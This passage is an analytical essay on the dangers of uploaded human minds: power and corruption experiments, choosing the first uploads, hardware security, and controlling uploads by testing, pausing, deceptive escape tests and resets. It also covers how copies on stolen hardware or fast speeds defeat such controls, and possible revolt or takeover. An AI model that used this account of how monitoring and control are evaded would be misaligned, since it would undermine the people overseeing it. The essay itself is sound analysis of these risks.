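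Locks and courts work because people are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. No one is strong enough to ignore everyone else, so even the strong gain from having laws. An upload that could outthink and hide from the police would gain much less from having laws.

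Fear of the law can't explain all good behaviour. American police solve only about one burglary in seven, yet most people don't commit burglary. Many people would presumably behave decently even if nobody could catch them. But even if only a few would not, an upload of one of them could do great harm if it had enough power.

Someone who worries about giving human motives more than human power may conclude that uploading is more dangerous than advanced AI. In principle, engineers could build an AI that had no selfish interests and wanted only what was good for people. An upload would have a human's selfish wishes from the start, and it might have a right to keep them. On this view, people should first learn to build trustworthy AI and then use it to police uploads, because human police could not keep up with them.

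This argument compares an ideal AI with an ordinary upload. Nobody yet knows how to build such an AI reliably, and a failed attempt might produce one with no conscience at all. Whether the AI or the upload is more dangerous therefore depends on how likely AI developers are to succeed. The argument is more convincing as a warning not to assume that a mind with human values is on our side.

Uploaded tyrants might be hard to satisfy, even if software gave each of them a virtual palace with virtual servants. Stalin could have had any luxury in the Soviet Union, but he seems to have cared much more about increasing his power. Tyrants also want admiration, and they want other people to live as they think best. Many cannot safely retire because they have made too many enemies.

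### Whether uploads could restrain one another

Large differences in power have often led to abuse, and uploading could create larger ones than any in history. A defender of uploading can reply that society will have time to plan and can start by uploading a group instead of one person. If the group has ten or more people and some turn out to be dangerous, the others can band together against them, as people do now.

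The value of this reply depends on how evenly the uploads share power. Suppose each of ten uploads independently has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of abusing great power. There is then a 97% chance that at least one will abuse it, but only about a 5% chance that a majority will. Ten uploads are therefore much safer than one if serious damage requires a majority, but much more dangerous if a single upload can cause it. The chances may not be independent, since all ten would face the same temptations.

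Competition could also undermine the arrangement if heavily edited uploads outperformed faithful ones. Someone who wanted to stay decent would then have to choose between changing and losing influence to those who had already changed.

Even well-meaning people might go wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A person's values develop in a life that affects perhaps a few hundred others, and nobody has ever had to decide what to do with a galaxy's resources. A kind person with a mistaken moral theory could do terrible things by applying it. One answer is that uploads would have plenty of time to think and need not decide everything at once, just as people already live with unsettled moral views. But today no confused person controls very much, and others can usually object before the damage is complete.

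An upload's values would change over time, as anyone's do. People usually approve of how their own values have changed, but they judge the change by their new values, so their approval is weak evidence that it was good. A child, for example, might be horrified by how little their adult self spends on toys. A better test of safety would be whether the people who trusted the original would still trust the upload after centuries of subjective time.

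A well-meaning upload could also cause a disaster by accident. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a catastrophic mistake in each subjective year, the risk over a 40-year career at normal speed would be 0.4%. At 1,000 times normal speed, the risk would be nearly 10% in one calendar year. The upload would have 1,000 times as long to check its plans, so its error rate might be much lower. But even very intelligent people make mistakes, and usually someone else is in a position to notice them.

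### What happens when experimenters hand out power

Experiments can partly test whether power changes people for the worse. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave students at a Swiss university power over one another's pay. They picked 162 of 478 students at random to be leaders. By default, a leader received 220 points, worth real money, and each follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, reducing the followers' total by 60 and leaving the group poorer overall.

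The experimenters increased some leaders' power by giving them three followers instead of one. Others had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. For *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university.

| Leader's position | Chose selfishly, Bendahan and colleagues (model estimate) | Chose selfishly, Giurge and colleagues (actual share) |
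|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having a fourth option made leaders more selfish in both experiments. Having more followers made them more selfish only in the Swiss experiment, although Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers gave less weight to moral principles when reasoning about unrelated dilemmas.

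The number of followers also affected how much each one lost, because the 60 points came from one person in some groups and from three people, at 20 points each, in others. Some Swiss leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. That tendency would put banks at risk, because a thief can take a few pence from each of a million accounts.

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% named the selfish option. They then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. They gave 72 of these leaders more power during the game, adding two followers after the fifth round and the chance to take 150 points after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who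 gained power. Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power.

Most of the change came when the bigger reward appeared. By the model's estimate, 20% of the leaders who would gain power chose selfishly in every one of the first five rounds. This rose to 25% once they had more followers and 39% once they could take 150 points. So the results may have less to do with power changing people than with people giving in to larger temptations. That is hardly more comforting for someone deciding whether to trust an upload, because the original person's good record may come from a life in which the rewards for cheating were small.

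The sums in the experiments were also small. The largest temptation in Giurge and colleagues' version was worth €7.50. People might behave better if they could ruin someone's life, or worse if they could gain a fortune.

Other experiments had mixed results. Hoeft and Mill had players contribute to a shared fund and let one of them punish the others. The punishers often abused this power for personal gain in every version of the game. But in *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) randomly chose students to manage a joint task, and these managers were slightly less willing than their assistants to excuse bad behaviour. In another of Kim and Guinote's studies, people cheated no more after writing about a time when they had power than after writing about lacking it.

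Some findings in this field are also unreliable. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment with more than twice as many people and confirmed only part of it. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* includes a claim that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone, but larger experiments have failed to reproduce this effect.

Testosterone may affect how people handle power. Bendahan and colleagues found that extra power had a greater effect on leaders with high levels of the hormone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told half of 206 people they would be the boss of a group task. According to PsyPost, the bosses with high testosterone became more narcissistic, but about 85% of the sample had low or average levels and showed no such change.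 *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between the hormone and how much money young adults shared in a game. That result doesn't rule out an effect that appears only when people gain power. If such an effect exists, an upload's response to power might depend partly on the hormone levels its engineers chose to simulate.

### Who ends up with power

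In an 1887 letter to Bishop Creighton, Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. His next line was "Great men are almost always bad men" (Econlib, 2013). This might mean that power makes people bad, or that bad people are better at getting it. An upload of a decent person is much more worrying if power makes people bad.

Kim and Guinote favour the second. They measured *dominance*, a tendency to be forceful and get one's own way, and found that supervisors had somewhat more of it than other workers. In one study, they asked people to report the total of five throws of a virtual die. Anyone who reported 14 or more could go on to a better-paid task, but the program always produced a total of 12. About a third of the participants lied. People with power at work lied more, but once Kim and Guinote allowed for dominance, the link with power was no longer statistically significant.

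That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accounting for dominance shrank the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth. The reduction was about the same in a later study of who had broken lockdown rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dominant people seem to be more dishonest and more likely to be in charge, but this explains little of the link between power and dishonesty in these two studies. Power may have its own effect, or some other difference between supervisors and other workers may explain the rest.

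The history of autocrats has the same problem on a larger scale, because most people who have held absolute power fought for it or had ruthless relatives. Stalin helped to organise a bank robbery in Tiflis in 1907 that killed about 40 people, long before he ruled a country. His later crimes are therefore weak evidence of what absolute power would do to a kind schoolteacher. Rulers who behave well may also be missing from the record of autocrats because they give up their power. When Franco died in 1975, King Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of the dictator's authority and helped to replace the dictatorship with a democracy. However, he later had to pay millions of euros in back taxes.

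Less dramatic cases may be a better guide to how an ordinary upload would behave. *Corruptions of power?* (2023) describes how the German Greens, when founding their party in the early 1980s, wanted their members of parliament to serve one term and then make way for others. Several decided to stay. They may have put their careers first, or sincerely believed that their experience made them more useful than a newcomer. An upload that had promised to give up its extra computing power after a year could easily reason the same way.

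Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argues that power corrupts for simple evolutionary reasons and that people can overcome them, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*. On this kind of account, a young revolutionary can honestly intend to rule for the good of all, unaware that power will change him. His ancestors left more children if they sincerely denounced the old leaders and then behaved like them once in power. An upload would inherit this tendency with the rest of human nature, while an AI written from scratch would not acquire it by accident. If this account is right, an upload's sincere promises are not enough, because the upload may not know how power will affect it.

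A reader of that page suggested another cause, that rulers believe their bad ideas are good because their yes-men say so. An upload that took advice mainly from copies of itself would be in the same position.

### The same power at a desk

The leaders in all these experiments were ordinary people with bodies, and so were Stalin and the German Greens. If power corrupts, it will also corrupt a human with as much computing power as an upload. A billionaire with 999 brain-equivalents of excellent software would face the same temptations as an upload and have as little to fear from other people. The two would also have the same motives, since the upload is a perfect copy of a human mind. To this extent, the danger lies in inequality. A law that limited computing power for uploads but not for humans would leave much of that danger in place.

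Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that biological people could come to depend on the goodwill of fast, copied uploads for survival. They could depend just as much on whoever owned enough capable AI systems, even if that owner had never been uploaded.

Three differences remain even when an upload and a human have the same power. One is that a fast upload has more subjective time to change, and other people have fewer chances to correct it. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a human, an election every four years would do almost nothing to restrain it, because 4,000 subjective years would pass between votes. A human with the same computing power would still see other people every day, and they may object to the human's plans.

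The same motives can also lead to different interests. A person who wants to stay alive needs clean air, working hospitals and food, as their neighbours do, while an upload with the same wish needs electricity and spare parts. If a factory that supplied its chips was poisoning a river, the upload might care about the victims but would not need to drink the water itself. A rich human can also escape many shared problems, though not all of them.

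The last difference is that a human with equal computing power will eventually die. Many tyrannies have weakened when the tyrant died, but an uploaded tyrant with good backups might rule indefinitely. Better medicine could reduce this difference, but no treatment yet lets anyone live for centuries.

The first of these differences disappears if the upload runs at normal speed. The others take years to matter, so during the first few months a perfect upload at normal speed would be about as dangerous as an equally powerful human with the same character.

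### Choosing whom to upload first

If the first uploads might gain a large and lasting lead, it matters a great deal who is uploaded first. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing these people to deciding what sort of god we would like. They would not leave the choice to a popular election. They suggest looking worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are compassionate, dislike conflict and care little about power. They would exclude people with convictions for violent crimes, brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders.

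Selection would take a long time. After applying, candidates would complete personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make tedious enough to deter anyone without a serious interest. The remaining candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could see how they behaved when they were not trying to impress anyone.

This should help keep out people who already seek power for bad reasons, but it would do much less about people whom power would change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people volunteer. Ten are dangerous from the start, 300 would become dangerous after gaining great power, and 690 would stay decent. The tests reject nine of the ten, but they cannot tell the other two groups apart and reject a fifth of each.

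| Volunteers | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous from the start | 10 | 1 |
| Would become dangerous with power | 300 | 240 |
| Would stay decent | 690 | 552 |
| Share who are or would become dangerous | 31% | 30% |

The tests remove nearly all the obvious villains but hardly change the risk. To do better, the selectors would have to give candidates real power and temptations, perhaps by raising the stakes slowly over several years. Even then, no candidate could have as much power during the trial as an upload might eventually have.

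Feygin and colleagues want to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that the others could stop any member who went wrong. They would also bar everyone on the uploading project, and their families, from being uploaded, because project members might feel pressure to volunteer. Both rules are sensible, but together they might leave few candidates, since many of the researchers who best understood the dangers might already be working on the project.

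A team of experts would probably also be unrepresentative. If the selectors looked for people who reasoned carefully about ethics, for example, they would probably choose a much higher proportion of atheists than there is in the world's population. Billions of religious people might reasonably object to a group that held great power over them and shared few of their beliefs. A more representative group would be fairer but might have less expertise. The first people chosen would also have a large say in who came next, and most people would overrate their own friends' qualifications.

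Practical constraints may matter more than any of these criteria. Because early scans will destroy the brain, the first volunteers may be people who are dying. Some of them would be admirable, but the project would have fewer people to choose from and less time to get to know them.

The choice of whom to upload first may also fall to somebody who doesn't want a careful process. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop where the neuroscientist Randal Koene wondered whether a single uploaded bad actor could become "a hegemonic god, of sorts". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that control of today's AI had gone to whichever corporate and military leaders grabbed it, rather than to anyone chosen for wisdom. A company that spent billions of dollars on the first human upload might well want to choose who is uploaded, and its founder might volunteer.

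## Who controls the hardware an uploaded mind runs on

A company that paid for the first human upload would probably also own the computers it ran on. It could then pause, copy, read, alter or delete the uploaded mind as it could any other program. A human with equal computing power is much less exposed, because stealing their computers would leave their memories, skills and opinions intact. Control of the hardware lets bad people misuse a good upload, but it also lets good people restrain a bad one.

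### What a controller or a thief could do

Sandberg (2014) observes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that anyone with access to an upload's computer could erase or change its mental states, and that someone could copy it without its ever finding out. Chomanski (2022) compares an upload in *Sims and Vulnerability* to a person with a device in their body that lets someone else alter their personality by remote control, or kill them at the press of a button.

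| What someone in control could do | Equipped human | Brain in a vat | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take away the computers | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the mind stops too |
| Deceive all the senses at once | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend the mind | Briefly, with an anaesthetic | Briefly, with an anaesthetic | For as long as the file lasts |
| Return the mind to an earlier state | No | No | Yes |
| Steal the mind without anyone missing it | No | No | Yes |

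Like an upload, a brain in a vat depends on its keepers, who can coerce, deceive or confine it. But nobody can copy or reset it, and a thief would have to take the whole tank and keep its pumps running. People who know the brain would notice that it was gone.

An upload of one to three petabytes would fit on 34 to 100 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. Suppose a bank's head of security is an upload and a thief steals a copy. The original keeps working and may never learn of the theft. The copy knows the alarm codes and how the guards would react to a break-in, and colleagues would recognise its voice on the telephone. If the copy refuses to help, the thief can restart it and try a different threat or lie. The head of security may be honest, so no test of its character would have prevented the robbery.

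A thief could also steal the equipped human's software, which might be just as good as an uploaded mind at breaking into networks. But the software would not have the human's private knowledge or the trust of the human's colleagues. The theft of an uploaded mind is therefore a special danger mainly when a crime requires a particular person.

Thieves might also demand a ransom for not hurting the copy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, mentions a worry that an upload's operating system could belong to someone who doesn't care about its interests. It adds that this may be more worrying for people who believe the upload would be them. Those people would presumably also pay a larger ransom.

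Sandberg proposed that uploads should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. He thought encryption and tamper-resistant computers might help. But encryption would also reduce safety, because it would prevent the police, as well as thieves, from reading an uploaded mind.

Chomanski doubts that laws would be enough, because the people who enforced them would be as selfish and ignorant as the people they were meant to restrain. As a warning, he cites studies that found no benefit to children from investigations by child protection services. He would rather let uploads pay competing companies to protect them, or choose which country to live in, so that a bad protector would lose customers or residents.

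Competition among hosting companies would help an upload that could switch between them, but switching is harder for software than for a person. The upload has to send a copy of itself to the new company and trust the old one to delete the copy it still holds. A dishonest company could keep that copy and demand a ransom later. An upload that wanted to commit crimes could also choose the company that scrutinized its customers least.

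### Whether attackers or defenders win

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether uploading had any predictable features that might make it catastrophically dangerous. They concluded that the risk seems closely tied to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Uploading looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

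Property matters because most arguments that copying will stay under control assume that somebody pays for it. Hanson argues that the cost of renting a computer limits copying, while Deutsch points to the cost of the hardware. Neither limit applies to an upload that can break into other people's computers. If an upload stole enough processing power for one copy in a week, and it and every copy did the same each week, there would be more than 1,000 uploads after ten weeks.

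One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction forum. A contributor there expected AI to arrive long before uploads and thought a highly competent AI could fairly easily hack or enslave an upload. In that case, an upload's safety would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

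Early evidence shows AI helping both. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AI systems have become much more capable since then.

Defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, but attackers need only one flaw, and a repair protects only the computers whose owners install it. AI may therefore help attackers more in the next few years, while much old software is still in use. Later it could help defenders more, especially if AI makes it easy to prove mathematically that a program does only what it should. Such a proof would not protect against a technician who takes a bribe.

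In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley sided with researchers who thought that engineers would have to redesign computers from the ground up to make them truly secure. Many computers contain smaller ones whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody had rigorously rebuilt these to resist modern attacks. Attackers can also learn secrets by measuring how long a chip takes to run a program, how much power it uses or what radio signals it gives off. An upload's enemies might learn something about its thoughts this way.

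He also discussed whether it is safer for everyone to use the same security system. A single well-funded system may be very hard to break into, but anyone who succeeds can then break into every computer that uses it. If most uploads ran on one company's software, a single flaw could expose them all, however different they were as people.

For now, an upload's need for computing power would protect against it running on stolen hardware better than computer security would. An upload that required 10^19 FLOP/s would need about 10,000 of the graphics processors used in the first Colossus cluster, connected by fast links. Together they would use several megawatts, about as much as several thousand homes. Criminals already steal processor time to generate cryptocurrency, but that work can be split among thousands of unconnected machines. An upload would have to take over a large part of a data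 centre, and the owner would probably notice. This protection will weaken as computers improve.

### Sudden and gradual arrival

Eckersley and Sandberg thought uploading would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first upload needs the largest computer in the world, there will be only a few uploads for some years, and governments can see how they behave. If the first upload arrives when any company can afford the hardware, there could be millions within months. Salamon warned that hardware might pile up for a long time before the software was ready, in which case there could be billions of copies almost as soon as there was one.

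Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely a sudden arrival is. His program generated 100,000 simulated futures. For each one, it randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for the price of computing, and the dates by which scanning and neuroscience would be good enough. The first upload arrives once the budget covers the necessary computing and both scanning and neuroscience are ready. Half of the successful futures had an upload by 2064, and only 2.4% had one before 2040.

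Sandberg then calculated how many uploads someone could run for $1 million on the day the first upload became possible. He chose that sum because an upload can compete with a human worker at roughly that price.

| What arrives last | Share of futures | Warning beforehand | Uploads that $1 million would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computing power | 56% | Long, because emulated animals come first | 0.001 to 1 |
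| Scanning | 8% | Not estimated, but a few brains may serve as templates for many uploads | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Possibly very little | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |

At 0.001 uploads per $1 million, the running example's 1,000 brain-equivalents would cost $1 trillion, which only a few governments could consider spending. At 1,000 uploads per $1 million, they would cost $1 million, which a successful gang could afford.

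The last row describes the most dangerous case. If neuroscience is the final obstacle, the field may seem stalled for decades, and society may stop paying attention. One discovery could then make uploading possible on computers that are already cheap. Sandberg admitted that his results depend heavily on his own guesses and was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme surpluses.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that an earlier version of the model had the price of computing approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. If the price keeps falling instead, uploads that arrive late will have even more spare hardware available to them.

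Whether such a surplus already exists depends on how much computing power the brain requires. A leading graphics processor performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs very roughly $30,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain requires 10^19 FLOP/s, so running one upload would take $300 million of processors. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 is right, $1 million of processors would run about 33 minds, though a faithful emulation would probably need more computing power than that estimate.

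On the higher estimate, hardware performance per dollar has to rise 300-fold before an upload costs $1 million. If the price of a processor stays the same and recent trends continue, that will take about 10 years for processing, 24 for memory and 34 for the links between chips. The surplus would then begin by about 2060. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed gave only a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. If both forecasts are roughly right, the gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for is unlikely. A gradual arrival becomes more likely if an emulation has to model individual molecules, because that would need far more powerful computers.

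AI could also make uploads arrive more suddenly. Some respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected uploads to come after human-level AI, if at all, and thought AI might speed up their development. An AI that solved the remaining problems in neuroscience within a year would leave little time to prepare.

Trying to develop uploading sooner is therefore a doubtful policy now. It would help only if uploads were running before the surplus appeared. If a project narrowly missed that deadline, uploads would arrive when computers were already cheap, and there would have been less time to improve security.

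### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, less firmly, that uploading may be safer if scientists scan brains before they fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the start. With a library of 10,000 scans, for instance, society could begin with 10,000 different people when neuroscientists learned how to run them. If scanning came last, the first successful scan might supply every upload for years, and all of them would have one person's loyalties and faults.

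Having the scans ready first would give the most varied starting population of uploads, and that variety would help decent uploads band together against dangerous ones. But understanding of the brain would then come last, and in Sandberg's model uploading arrives with little warning in that case.

A library of scans would also be worth stealing decades before anybody could run them, because the thieves, or whoever bought the disks from them, could keep the scans until the technology existed. The people scanned couldn't make the stolen copies useless, as they could a stolen password by changing it. Anyone who builds such a library should probably protect it as though the uploads were already running.

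### The conditional case for open research

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the case for secrecy also depends on computer security. Publishing the technology should make uploading safer if owners can keep the computers secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They thought some arguments favoured the view that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

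Publishing the software that runs uploaded minds has some plausible advantages when computers are secure. One company or government would find it harder to gain a long lead, and outsiders could check the software for hidden controls. An upload could also read the program it ran on. But if computers are insecure, anyone who can break into a data centre can use the same software to fill it with uploaded minds.

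If Eckersley was right when he told Open Philanthropy a year later that secure hardware would need a new design, the paper's condition had not yet been met. The paper could still be right, because engineers might finish the redesign before anyone can upload a person. But a project that begins in secret can still publish its program later, and nobody can take a program back once it is published. It is therefore safer to wait for secure computers before publishing, unless secrecy would give a decisive lead to the kind of founder who volunteers to be uploaded first.

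Researchers could publish the software for running an emulation but keep the brain scans private, as hospitals use published methods without publishing patients' records. They could also publish the security software first, because it is less useful to attackers and outside review of it helps defenders more.

### Testing and pausing an upload

The access that makes an upload easy to abuse could also make it easier to trust. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon proposed testing an upload repeatedly, restarting it from the beginning each time, and then giving it a carefully limited role. She compared this to the *panopticon*, a prison design in which the inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People in such a system would be more predictable than they are as individuals.

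Salamon and Shulman wanted uploads mainly as a safer stage on the way to advanced AI. If a country with a four-year lead ran its uploads at 1,000 times normal speed, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before rivals caught up. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon added that people could use existing psychology to choose candidates and design institutions before the technology arrived. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) thought it would be reassuring if the first widely used uploads were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the human population or the existing order.

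An upload's operator can pause it, and it can do nothing while paused. If it has begun to behave strangely, the operator can study it for a month before deciding what to do, or restore it to a state from before the trouble started. This is a safety advantage over a human with equal computing power, who could do a lot of damage in that month. An employer can suspend a human worker, but the worker keeps everything they know and can plan revenge.

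The advantage shrinks as the upload gets faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, an operator who checks the upload every hour leaves it unsupervised for six subjective weeks at a time. To check it once every subjective day, the operator would have to pause it every 86 seconds. If each check took ten minutes, the upload would spend most of its time paused, and its average speed would fall from 1,000 times normal to about 126. That slowdown would put a company in a race at a serious disadvantage, but the upload would still do four months of thinking a day.

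Pausing also works only while the operator controls every copy. If an upload has sent a copy of itself to a stolen data centre, pausing the original does not stop the copy. The safeguard therefore depends, like Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis, on whether the defenders can keep their computers secure.

The danger also depends on who operates the hardware. Salamon joked that Big Brother could use restarts to keep people's goals as he wanted them, and noted that one family of uploads might take over the hardware by hacking. Uploads' loyalty to the existing order is reassuring only if that order is decent, because a dictator's loyalty tests would work just as well as a democracy's and could supply the obedient copies that Shulman imagined in the police and the army.

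### Emma the emulation

Testing a mind this way may also wrong it. At a conference, Koene argued that clinical trials are better run on emulations than on people because researchers could undo any damage. The New Atlantis pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no ethical difference between an emulation and a human. Restoring a saved copy returns the upload to health, but a mind has still gone through the trial.

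*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the fullest version of this objection through a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is too disordered to have beliefs. Once she can think clearly, the company places her in virtual worlds and tempts her to act against humanity, often letting her believe she has escaped. Whenever she makes a bad choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also give her experiences of betrayal and bereavement to see whether her loyalty survives.

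This stage lasts about ten million subjective years. OpenMind then tests groups of copies for billions more years before selling her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs Emma. Three of them follow almost directly from using control of the hardware as a safeguard:

- **Deception.** A test of how Emma behaves when free has to make her believe that she is free. The company therefore has to lie to her about where she is and whether her friends are real.
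- **Confinement.** She has committed no crime, and people normally think it wrong to imprison the innocent, however comfortable the prison.
- **Destruction.** The company deletes many copies completely. If each was a person, it has killed many people.

The others include brainwashing, constant surveillance, unpaid work and the infliction of suffering. Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating emulations until somebody has shown how to make them safe ethically, but they do not claim that this is impossible.

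OpenMind could reply that it deletes copies in self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that most of the copies threatened nobody when the company deleted them. They compare the deletions to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities might one day cause a catastrophe. The company also knowingly created the danger. Storing the copies as backups instead of deleting them would only postpone the problem, since someone would have to decide which to keep and for how long.

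The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat Emma worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if all companies reason like this, they create the race they use as an excuse. That is a good reason for companies to make a joint agreement, but it is less useful to a company whose rivals have already refused one.

The argument also doesn't depend on being certain that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Ten million years is about 125,000 lifetimes of 80 years, so even at 1%, the expected harm of the testing would equal that of putting about 1,250 people through it for life.

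Their case is strongest against minds like Emma, who is not an upload of a particular person. Her years of confusion come from averaging thousands of brains, and her engineers have to build her values by trial and error. A faithful upload would wake up sane, with the values of an adult other people already knew. It would need far less testing, and nobody would need to brainwash it unless the original had been dangerous.

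Consent is also easier for an upload, because the original person exists beforehand and can be asked. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma could not agree to the process that forms her, because she does not exist before it, and could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her. Volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes agree to be misled for a while, and someone about to be uploaded could agree to a month of tests on similar terms. Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves personal identity, people could also arrange protection for their uploads in advance.

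Such consent has limits. A volunteer in an experiment can walk out, so an upload would need a way to ask for the tests to stop, and its testers would have to honor the request. A person can hardly consent on behalf of a copy that has lived apart for ten years and no longer agrees with them.

Deceiving an upload too often might also make it less safe. An upload that knows it may be in a test has a reason to behave well, which makes it safer for a time. But after its testers have fooled it fifty times, it may mistake a real emergency for another test and act as if the people in it weren't real.

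### Mistreatment as a cause of revolt

Deutsch argued in his 2019 essay that cruelty to artificial minds is dangerous as well as wrong. He was writing about AGIs, but his reasons apply at least as well to uploads. He argued that people whose makers had left them unable to choose their own path would be morally entitled to rebel, like any slave or victim of brainwashing, and that sooner or later some would. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of one of his talks, describes trying to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. His remedy is to give all people, biological or not, full human rights and membership of the same culture.

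An upload that remembers being a free citizen would probably resent captivity as much as anyone, and people who would never otherwise have harmed others might do so to escape. A company could therefore make a safe upload dangerous just by holding it captive, without editing it. A human with equal computing power who is free and well paid has no such grievance, so the upload's extra danger in this case comes from how other people treat it.

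The revolt might not succeed. Most slave revolts in history failed, even though slave owners couldn't pause their slaves or read their plans. Resetting an upload daily could also stop resentment from building up. The most thorough oppression might therefore be fairly safe for the oppressor, at least until somebody stole a copy or left a flaw in the software. Deutsch's argument applies most strongly to control that is harsh enough to make an upload want to escape but too loose to prevent it.

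Deutsch also listed enslaved AGIs among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use. An upload that its owner has completely subdued may never rebel, but it will do whatever the owner wants, so other people have to fear the owner. Outsiders have reason to object to this obedience as well as to rebellion.

Full rights would not make every upload safe, since some free people commit crimes, but they would still allow some uses of the hardware as a safeguard. The police can arrest a human suspect with good cause, and a court could let them pause an uploaded suspect on similar grounds, with a time limit so that the pause did not outlast the upload's friends. People who work in intelligence or guard nuclear weapons accept vetting and supervision that would be intolerable if imposed on everyone, and they can resign. An upload with dangerous abilities could accept similar terms if it also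 received pay and had the right to leave.

Routine resets and secret deletions would be much harder to defend on these terms. A society that gave them up would lose some of its control over uploads, but it would also give fewer uploads a reason to fight it.
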